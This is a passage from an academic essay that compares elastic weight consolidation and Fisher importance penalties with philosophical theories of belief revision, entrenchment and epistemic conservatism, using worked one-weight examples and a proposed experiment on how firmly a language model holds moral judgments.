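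Recent work applies Fisher-based penalties to behaviour with some moral content, usually to preserve a model's safety training while it learns something else. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety as the old task and ordinary fine-tuning as the new one. It adapts elastic weight consolidation, among other methods, and uses it with both harmless and poisoned training data. In *Act on What You See* (2026), a robot first learns to move considerately among people, then learns to slow down or stop when a collision lies ahead. The penalty protects the considerate behaviour during the later training.

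That design computes its scores from squared gradients of the training loss on safe scenes, so it may protect the robot's most reliable habits least, as with the confident judgments discussed earlier. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) may have the same weakness, because it computes Fisher information from the labels in the data. It splits each update into a part that affects safety and a part that serves the new task, applies the Fisher penalty to the safety part, and penalises the other part separately. It reports up to 50 percent less drift away from safe behaviour, but that figure can't be credited to the importance scores alone because the method combines several penalties.

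*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines the risk to guard models, which screen the requests and answers of other systems. Its method penalises changes in a guard model's internal activity along directions associated with safety, and scales the penalty for each direction by what it calls a Fisher weight. This weight is the average squared activity that safe inputs produce along the direction, so it is not Fisher information in the usual sense. The method recomputes the weights every 50 training steps, so the ranking shifts during the training it is supposed to constrain.

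Another approach, *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), penalises KL divergence from the original model's outputs and adjusts the penalty according to how harmful a second model rates the current training example or behaviour. This is like an agent examining new information before deciding whether to accept it, which the AGM postulate of Success forbids. The adjustment has little to do with how entrenched the model's old judgments were.

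The closest link to entrenchment comes from a theoretical paper. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) treats alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests and getting medical facts right, and assumes that the model performs all of them perfectly before fine-tuning. The damage to a skill is then the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on that skill's own data. For a small change in the weights Δ, this is approximately

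½ Δᵀ F Δ

with the full Fisher matrix for that skill. Alignment as a whole fails as soon as one critical skill falls below an acceptable level. "The model is aligned" therefore behaves like a conjunction, and is exactly as hard to overturn as its most fragile part, as conjunctiveness requires.

A separate matrix for each skill is finer than a single set of scores for all safe behaviour, but it is still coarse, because refusing to help with a poisoning and refusing to write an insult may belong to the same skill. Checking whether the scores rank them correctly would require comparing the two refusals with each other.

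### An experiment on moral judgments

No published study appears to compare importance scores with the firmness of a network's moral judgments, but the methods needed for one exist. A researcher could choose 200 judgments that a language model makes reliably and write many versions of each question, keeping some aside for testing. The list should include both common and rare judgments at each level of gravity, so that gravity and frequency vary independently. It should also include rules of grammar and etiquette for comparison.

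For each judgment, the researcher would measure the margin m by which the model prefers its verdict to the opposite one, and the gradient g of that margin with respect to the weights. The formula from the two-weight judge then gives an estimate of the cost of overturning,

λm² / (2 gᵀF⁻¹g)

with a small constant added to each score to avoid division by zero. The next step is to take a fresh copy of the model for every judgment, train it on the opposite verdict, and count the steps until it gives that verdict on the questions kept aside. The researcher could then check whether judgments with a higher estimated cost take longer to overturn.

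How well importance scores predict what survives later training depends greatly on whether that training includes the importance penalty, as the two-weight judge shows. Its weights are both 1, their scores are 4 and 1, and each act in the table has a new target rating of −1. Plain training here means gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.01.

| Judgment | Cost of overturning, with λ at 1 | Steps of plain training until it fails | Smallest λ that saves it |
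|---|---|---|---|
| A: an act that only harms is wrong | 2 | 69 | 0.25 |
| C: an act that harms and breaks a promise is wrong | 1.6 | 55 | 0.63 |
| B: an act that only breaks a promise is wrong | 0.5 | 69 | 1 |

With the penalty, the importance scores rank the judgments correctly, and A survives at the weakest setting. Without it, C fails first, then A and B fail at the same moment, although A's score is four times as high as B's. Plain gradient descent doesn't use the scores, so they can't slow it down. A positive result with the penalty would therefore be partly built in. It would show that the penalty works as designed, but not whether the scores had detected any firmness that was already there.

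A third version would mix old training data into the new. The old loss then penalizes the change directly, and in the two-weight judge this penalty equals the importance penalty. In a large network, the two can differ for all the reasons that make the quadratic penalty inaccurate, so this version would test how well the scores substitute for the old data.

This measure contains the squared margin, so it may predict resistance only because confident judgments take longer to overturn. The researcher should therefore also test m² / (gᵀg), which uses the same margin and gradient but treats all weights as equally important. The Fisher importance scores are useful here only if they improve on that simpler prediction. With 200 judgments, a correlation of 0.2 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.33, which is enough to detect a weak relationship but not to measure it precisely.

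Resistance to training is only one kind of firmness. Before any retraining, the researcher could put each judgment through tests like those of Slocum and colleagues. To test the generality of the judgment that one should keep promises, the researcher might ask the model to plan a busy week for someone who has promised to help a friend move house, without mentioning that promises bind. A debate would test robustness, and people's ratings of how serious each wrong is would give a standard for moral weight. If the scores predicted how many steps of training a judgment withstands, but not how it fares in these tests, they would measure little more than how hard the judgment is to train away. If they also predicted the results of the debates after allowing for the margin, that would be the first direct evidence that a weight's importance to past loss is related to how firmly a model holds a moral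 view.

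## What does the balance between stability and plasticity decide?

Whether a judgment survives further training depends on more than its importance score. Take a network with a single weight θ that ends the old task at 1, and consider the judgment that θ is positive. The new data favour −1, with a loss of ½(θ + 1)². Elastic weight consolidation then minimizes

½(θ + 1)² + (λF/2) · (θ − 1)²

and the weight settles at

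θ = (λF − 1) / (λF + 1)

The network keeps the judgment only if λF is greater than 1. The old data determine F, but the engineer chooses λ. The table shows where two such weights, with scores of 4 and 1, end up under the new loss above.

| λ | Weight with a score of 4 | Weight with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.11, judgment lost | −0.67, judgment lost |
| 0.5 | 0.33, judgment kept | −0.33, judgment lost |
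| 2 | 0.78, judgment kept | 0.33, judgment kept |

As with the two-weight judge, the scores determine which judgment fails first, and λ determines whether both fail, one does, or neither.

The new data can reverse this order. If the new loss has curvature c instead of 1, a weight stays positive only if λF exceeds c. Suppose c is 10 for the weight with a score of 4 and still 1 for the other. With λ at 2, the higher-scoring weight ends at −0.11 and its judgment fails, while the other weight's judgment survives. AGM revision has no measure of how strongly new information opposes a belief.

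Probability theory gives a value for λ. Huszár (2017) explains in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that the curvature of the old loss is roughly the Fisher information times the number of old cases, so λ should be the number of old cases if the new loss is a sum over cases. But the bell curve in the derivation tends to be too narrow when data are limited, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced that number with an adjustable setting. They chose it by hyperparameter search, trying several values and keeping the one that performed best.

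This is still normal practice. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that engineers must tune λ because they don't know it in advance. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried λ values of 12, 25, 75, 125 and 175 for reinforcement learning agents and kept 25. In the one-weight example, a judgment whose weight had a score of 0.03 would survive at 75 and fail at 25, although λ would have been chosen without regard to that judgment.

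Sometimes no value of λ lets a network both retain old tasks and learn new ones well. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained on four tasks in a row. With a small λ, the network learned all four but had forgotten much of the earlier ones by the end. With a large λ, it did poorly on the third and fourth tasks even right after training on them.

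### Revision that may reject its input

An AGM agent has no such setting, because she always accepts the new sentence in full. Logicians who found this unrealistic have proposed several alternatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a new sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Otherwise she keeps her old beliefs.

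In David Makinson's screened revision, an agent has a set of core beliefs. She rejects any sentence that contradicts a core belief, and accepts all others without giving up any of the core. In shielded contraction, she similarly has a set of sentences she is willing to retract, and if asked to give up anything else, she changes nothing. An agent whose core includes "torture is wrong" would keep that belief whatever anyone told her.

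In these three operations, the agent either makes the whole requested change or refuses it. An importance penalty usually produces a partial change. With λF at 4, the weight in the example moves from 1 to 0.6, so the network keeps its judgment in a weaker form. This looks more like selective revision, in which the agent accepts only part of what she hears. She first replaces the new sentence with a weaker one that follows from it, then revises her beliefs by that weaker sentence in the ordinary way.

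The resemblance is exact if training reaches the lowest possible sum of new loss and penalty. Let ℓ be the new loss at that point. Any other setting with a new loss of ℓ or less must have at least as large a penalty, since otherwise its sum would be lower. If the penalty is used to measure distance, the final setting is therefore the nearest one where the new loss is at most ℓ. Grove's spheres give the same result when an agent revises by the sentence "the new loss is at most ℓ". That sentence follows from the full lesson, which is that the new loss is as low as it can be. When λF is 4, the network in effect accepts that θ is no higher than 0.6.

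λ determines how much of the lesson the network learns, and the importance scores determine what it loses in the process. This follows from the definitions and isn't a published theorem. It is limited because ℓ is known only after training. But unlike Aravanis's theorem, it constrains the outcome, because the scores fix the distances before the new training begins.

An input can also come with a degree of firmness. Fermé and Rott (2004), in *Revision by comparison*, describe an agent who follows an instruction to accept one sentence at least as firmly as another. In their example, a colleague says that Graham is negotiating with a very large company, and that this is as certain as his offer from a medium-sized one. The agent accepts the news if she believes in the offer firmly enough, but if her belief in the offer is weaker than her doubts about the negotiations, she ends up unsure of both.

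The attempt to accept the news then fails but still has an effect. Training that fails to reverse a network's judgment can likewise weaken that judgment. Fermé and Rott use comparisons because they think the numbers in rival theories have no clear meaning. The same objection applies to λ, whose best value can change by orders of magnitude depending on the code that computes the importance scores.

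The penalty has no counterpart to a core belief, because a strong enough new loss can move any weight. But a particular kind of training may be unable to reverse a judgment. Suppose the weight sets the probability of "wrong" and the new loss is the average log-loss. If every new label is "not wrong", the slope of that loss at even odds is exactly ½, however many examples there are. If λF times the weight's old value is more than ½, no number of these examples can reverse the judgment. An engineer can still reverse it by multiplying the new loss by a large enough number.

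Freezing a weight amounts to an infinite penalty on changing it, but changes to other weights may still reverse the network's judgment. To imitate screened revision, engineers would have to list core judgments, test the network on them after training, and discard the new weights if it failed any test. They would have to choose the judgments by content, because they can't tell from importance scores which ones belong on the list.

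### How penalties accumulate and fade

Importance scores build up when a network learns many tasks in a row. Suppose ten tasks each give a weight a score of 1 and leave it at the same value. With λ at 1, an eleventh task whose loss has a curvature of 1 moves the weight 1/11 of the way to that task's optimum. After a hundred such tasks, the next one moves it 1/101 of the way.

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) argue in *NORACL* that as any network of fixed size learns more tasks, more of its weights become important to earlier ones, so it loses room to learn even if a new task doesn't conflict with the old ones. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, call the extreme case catastrophic remembering, by analogy with catastrophic forgetting.

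One remedy is to let old scores fade. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) gives a simple rule:

total score = score from the latest task + γ · previous total

With γ at 0.9 and a score of 1 from each task, the total cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a new task always moves the weight at least 1/11 of the way. Online elastic weight consolidation, the version that Raghunathan and colleagues use, keeps a moving average of the scores instead. With the same fading rate, this average is the faded sum divided by 10, so replacing the sum with the average changes only the λ required. The online version also measures each weight's movement from its value at the end of the most recent task.

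If a weight mattered for only one early task, its score falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten more tasks and to below 0.1 after twenty-two, even if none of those tasks provided evidence against the judgments the weight supports.

Bonnet and colleagues build forgetting into the probability theory. Their network keeps a mean and a variance for each weight, and learns faster where the variance is large. If it remembers everything, the variance shrinks towards zero and learning stops. They therefore make it remember only the last N batches or tasks, so that the variance levels off at

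1 / (N · curvature + 1 / starting variance)

With N at 10 and the other two quantities at 1, this is 1/11. On a sequence of 200 scrambled-digit tasks, the method was more accurate than online elastic weight consolidation and better able to learn further tasks. In another test, the network learned to recognise families of animals from a different set of species in each task. After three tasks, it still had 93 percent accuracy on the first task, compared with 72 percent for an ordinary network.

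Forgetting in this method removes protection and also pulls each weight's mean back towards its starting value, so a judgment that no recent case has tested gradually weakens on its own. Fading the importance scores in elastic weight consolidation makes the weights easier to change but leaves the judgment in place until new training changes it.

Raghunathan and colleagues instead let the network grow. Their method adds neurons to a layer when its existing neurons are all in use and its weights are too important to change. The new neurons start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them does not change the network's outputs. The resulting networks were at least as accurate as fixed networks sized with advance knowledge of the tasks, and had 10 to 20 percent fewer weights.

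When a network grows, its new weights have an importance score of zero, so later training can change them without penalty. If the new neurons respond to an old case, these changes can reverse the network's answer to it, so that judgment loses its entrenchment as soon as the network grows. Accuracy on the old tasks still held up well in these experiments, presumably because the later tasks created little pressure to reverse the old answers.

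Becoming rigid isn't always a fault in a network. If eleven equally informative tasks bear on the same question, the eleventh should move the answer by only 1/11. The encyclopedia's distinction between revision and updating helps to show when old evidence should fade. Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she hears that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she hears that somebody has since put a book there, she shouldn't conclude this, because the world has changed. Fading suits old evidence that may have gone out of date, such as evidence about prices or manners. It is much harder to see how learning twenty other tasks could make the case against torture out of date.

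### Counting the first task twice

Huszár mainly objects to how Kirkpatrick and colleagues combine the penalties from several tasks. They say that a network learning task C after A and B can have two penalties, one for moving away from its weights after A and one for moving away from its weights after B. But the penalty for A already applied while the network learned B, so the weights after B were a compromise between the two tasks. Adding the penalty for A again counts the data from A twice.

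A single weight shows how large the bias can be. Suppose tasks A, B and C have their optima at 0, 1 and 2, each with a curvature of 1, and λ is 1. Training on all three together would put the weight at 1. In sequence, the weight is at 0 after A and at ½ after B. With separate penalties anchored at 0 and ½, it ends at 0.83 after C. The general result is

½ · (optimum of A) + ⅙ · (optimum of B) + ⅓ · (optimum of C)

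so task A has three times as much influence as B, only because it came first. Huszár proposes a single penalty that adds up all the scores and measures movement from the latest weights. In this example the penalty has a score of 2 and its centre at ½, and the weight ends at 1, as it should.

Huszár's journal letter the next year, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, nonetheless called the method "remarkably effective." Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) defended their penalty as "empirically valid" in the title of their *Reply to Huszár*. The two positions are compatible. Huszár had pointed out that engineers can offset the bias by giving later tasks a larger λ, and that automatic tuning might do this without anyone noticing. Good results therefore don't show that the penalty weighs the tasks correctly. The bias matters for entrenchment even if accuracy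 doesn't suffer, since it makes a judgment harder to overturn simply because the network learned it early.

### How should an entrenchment ordering change?

The AGM theory describes a single revision. Doyle (2013), in *Mechanics and Mental Change*, points out that it doesn't specify how the entrenchment ordering should change afterwards. Elastic weight consolidation goes further by including a rule for combining old importance scores with new ones.

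The best-known principles for repeated revision are four postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published in 1997. The postulates describe an agent who learns p and then q.

- If q implies p, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had learned only q.
- If q implies not-p, the same holds.
- If learning only q would have led her to believe p, she also believes p after learning p and then q.
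- If learning only q would not have led her to believe not-p, learning p and then q doesn't lead her to believe it either.

The idea behind all four is that learning p should preserve the order among the worlds where p is true and the order among the worlds where p is false. Only the position of one group relative to the other should change. The encyclopedia reports wide disagreement about exactly how to make this change.

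The second postulate fails for training with a penalty. Suppose a weight starts at 1, with a score of 1 and λ at 1. A lesson with its optimum at −1 and a curvature of 1 moves the weight to 0. If the scores are added, as Huszár recommends, the total score becomes 2, and a later lesson with its optimum at 1 and the same curvature brings the weight back only to 0.33. The later lesson alone would have left the weight at 1, so the earlier lesson still affects the result even though the later one contradicts it.

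It is reasonable for earlier evidence to keep some influence when later evidence conflicts with it. If one study finds a drug harmful and another finds it safe, a doctor shouldn't ignore the first study. The postulate suits an agent who completely accepts each new sentence, because she then regards any earlier sentence that contradicts it as false. A network trained with a penalty learns each lesson only in part.

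Abhaya Nayak's 1994 account fits training better. In his model, new information is another entrenchment ordering rather than a single sentence, and the agent merges it with her own. A new task resembles this because its loss ranks possible weight settings from best to worst instead of dividing them into allowed and forbidden ones. Training then combines this ranking with the one from the old penalty. But orderings contain no amounts, so they can't be added. Elastic weight consolidation can add a loss to a penalty only because λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss.

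### Mistaken judgments

The penalty protects a mistaken judgment as strongly as a sound one. Suppose a network has learned from incorrect labels that left-handed people are untrustworthy. The weight is at 1, and λF is 3. Engineers then train the network on correct labels, for which the loss has its optimum at −1 and a curvature of 1. The weight stops at 0.5, so the prejudice survives. The same penalty would have protected a correct judgment from prejudiced new labels.

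Tuning λ can make this worse. If the old test data contain the same wrong labels as the old training data, every mistaken judgment the network retains will count as a success. Fading does not solve the problem either, because it lowers the protection of mistaken and sound judgments at the same rate.

A defender can reply that an agent's false beliefs can be deeply entrenched too. Belief revision theory focuses, in the encyclopedia's words, on "consistency rather than truthfulness", and leaves the study of how to reach true beliefs to learning theory. The defender can conclude that a network's mistakes don't disqualify its importance scores as an entrenchment ordering.

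Philosophers have long debated whether it is reasonable to protect beliefs in this way. Epistemic conservatism is the view that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. The best argument for it comes from forgotten evidence. Someone who learned at school that E = mc² may no longer remember any of the evidence, but it would be strange to say that she should therefore stop believing it. A network under elastic weight consolidation is in a similar position, since the method assumes that the old data are gone. Another argument for conservatism is that changing one's mind takes effort, which is wasted if there is no reason to change.

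Critics object that conservatism favors a belief merely because it was held first. The philosopher Richard Feldman imagined a detective who knows that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime. She finds good evidence against Lefty and believes he did it, then finds equally good evidence against Righty. Conservatism seems to let her keep believing that Lefty is guilty, when she should suspend judgment. Richard Foley objected that the view could make a belief rational even for someone with better reasons to reject it.

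Kevin McCain answered both objections by adding that a belief loses its protection if the person has better reasons for the opposite belief, or if she has equally good reasons for the opposite belief and that belief fits the rest of her beliefs equally well. On this version, the detective has to suspend judgment.

The one-weight network can model the detective's case. Let a weight of 1 stand for Lefty's guilt and −1 for Righty's, and set both F and the new curvature to 1, so that the evidence on each side is equally strong. With λ at 1, the weight settles at 0, which points to neither suspect. With λ at 2, it settles at 0.33, which still points to Lefty. With λ at 0.5, it settles at −0.33, which points to Righty, whose evidence happened to come last.

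So λ also measures how conservative the training is. At the value derived from probability theory, the penalty represents only the old evidence and gives a judgment no extra weight for being older. A larger λ gives old judgments more weight than their evidence supports, and a smaller one gives them less. Engineers who tune λ for performance therefore choose a degree of conservatism without having to ask whether it is justified.

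The reply that entrenchment is also conservative therefore succeeds only in part. It answers the complaint that importance scores protect false judgments. But in the version of conservatism that best withstands the objections, a belief loses all protection when there are good reasons against it. Importance scores, by contrast, stay the same when evidence shows that an old data source was fraudulent, unless engineers change them.

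### Force and reasons

Doyle thinks that theories of ideal rationality neglect resistance to belief change, since few people could act on being told that everything they know is wrong, even if they believed it. He proposes to describe this resistance with concepts from mechanics. Inertia resists changes in motion, friction opposes motion, and elasticity pulls a deformed object back to its original shape.

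Elastic weight consolidation is elastic in the sense that the weights return to their old values if an engineer removes the new loss and continues training with the penalty alone. This happens even though there is no new reason for the old judgments.

Doyle applies these concepts to reason maintenance systems, programs that record why they hold each belief. A reason has the form "A without B gives C". For instance, believing that Sasha is a bird, without believing that Sasha cannot fly, gives the belief that Sasha can fly. To remove a conclusion, the system traces the reasons that support it and defeats one of their assumptions. If the conclusion has another source of support, the system must defeat that too. In the mechanical description, the basic reasons are the system's mass and its conclusions are its position. The work of a change is the number of reasons and conclusions that change.

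Suppose Vera's beliefs about the drug trial worked like this. She has concluded from her colleague's account that the hospital wronged the patient, that it owes him an apology, and that someone should review the trial. Then the file shows that the colleague had confused two patients. Vera gives up the account and the three conclusions that depended on it, so the work is 4. If thirty conclusions had depended on the account, the work would have been 31, but she would still have given them all up.

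In a network with an importance penalty, conclusions that depend on the same weight help to preserve it. Suppose Vera's three judgments all depend on one weight with a value of 1, and each adds 1 to the weight's importance score. With λ at 1, a correction with its optimum at −1 and a curvature of 1 moves the weight to 0.5, and all three judgments survive. If only one judgment had depended on the weight, the same correction would have moved it to 0. The penalty therefore makes a change harder when more conclusions depend on the weight, whereas in Doyle's system a sufficient reason produces the change however many conclusions it affects.

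Doyle also suggests that a belief is, roughly, more entrenched if it lies close to the basic beliefs or has several independent derivations. His earlier report, *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change* (Doyle, 2010), criticizes theories of entrenchment because they don't explain why one belief becomes more entrenched than another, and so predict little. This criticism doesn't apply to importance scores, since anyone with the network and the old data can compute them. But the scores measure how much depends on a weight, whereas derivations show what supports a belief.

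The closest thing to a recorded reason in elastic weight consolidation comes from the end of Huszár's paper, where he shows how to keep a separate penalty for each old task without counting any task twice. He does this by working out where each task alone would have put the weights. In the example with optima at 0, 1 and 2, the separate penalty for B is centred on 1, although the weight was only at ½ after B. Engineers can then drop the penalty for one task and leave the others in place. Huszár meant this for revisiting old data, but engineers could also use it to remove the protection from judgments the network learned from a fraudulent dataset.

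This is still much coarser than defeating a reason, because a task may contain millions of examples, only some of them fraudulent. Also, a reason maintenance system withdraws a conclusion when it loses its last support, but dropping the penalty doesn't withdraw the network's judgments. The prejudice about left-handed people would lose its protection but remain in the weights until further training changed them.
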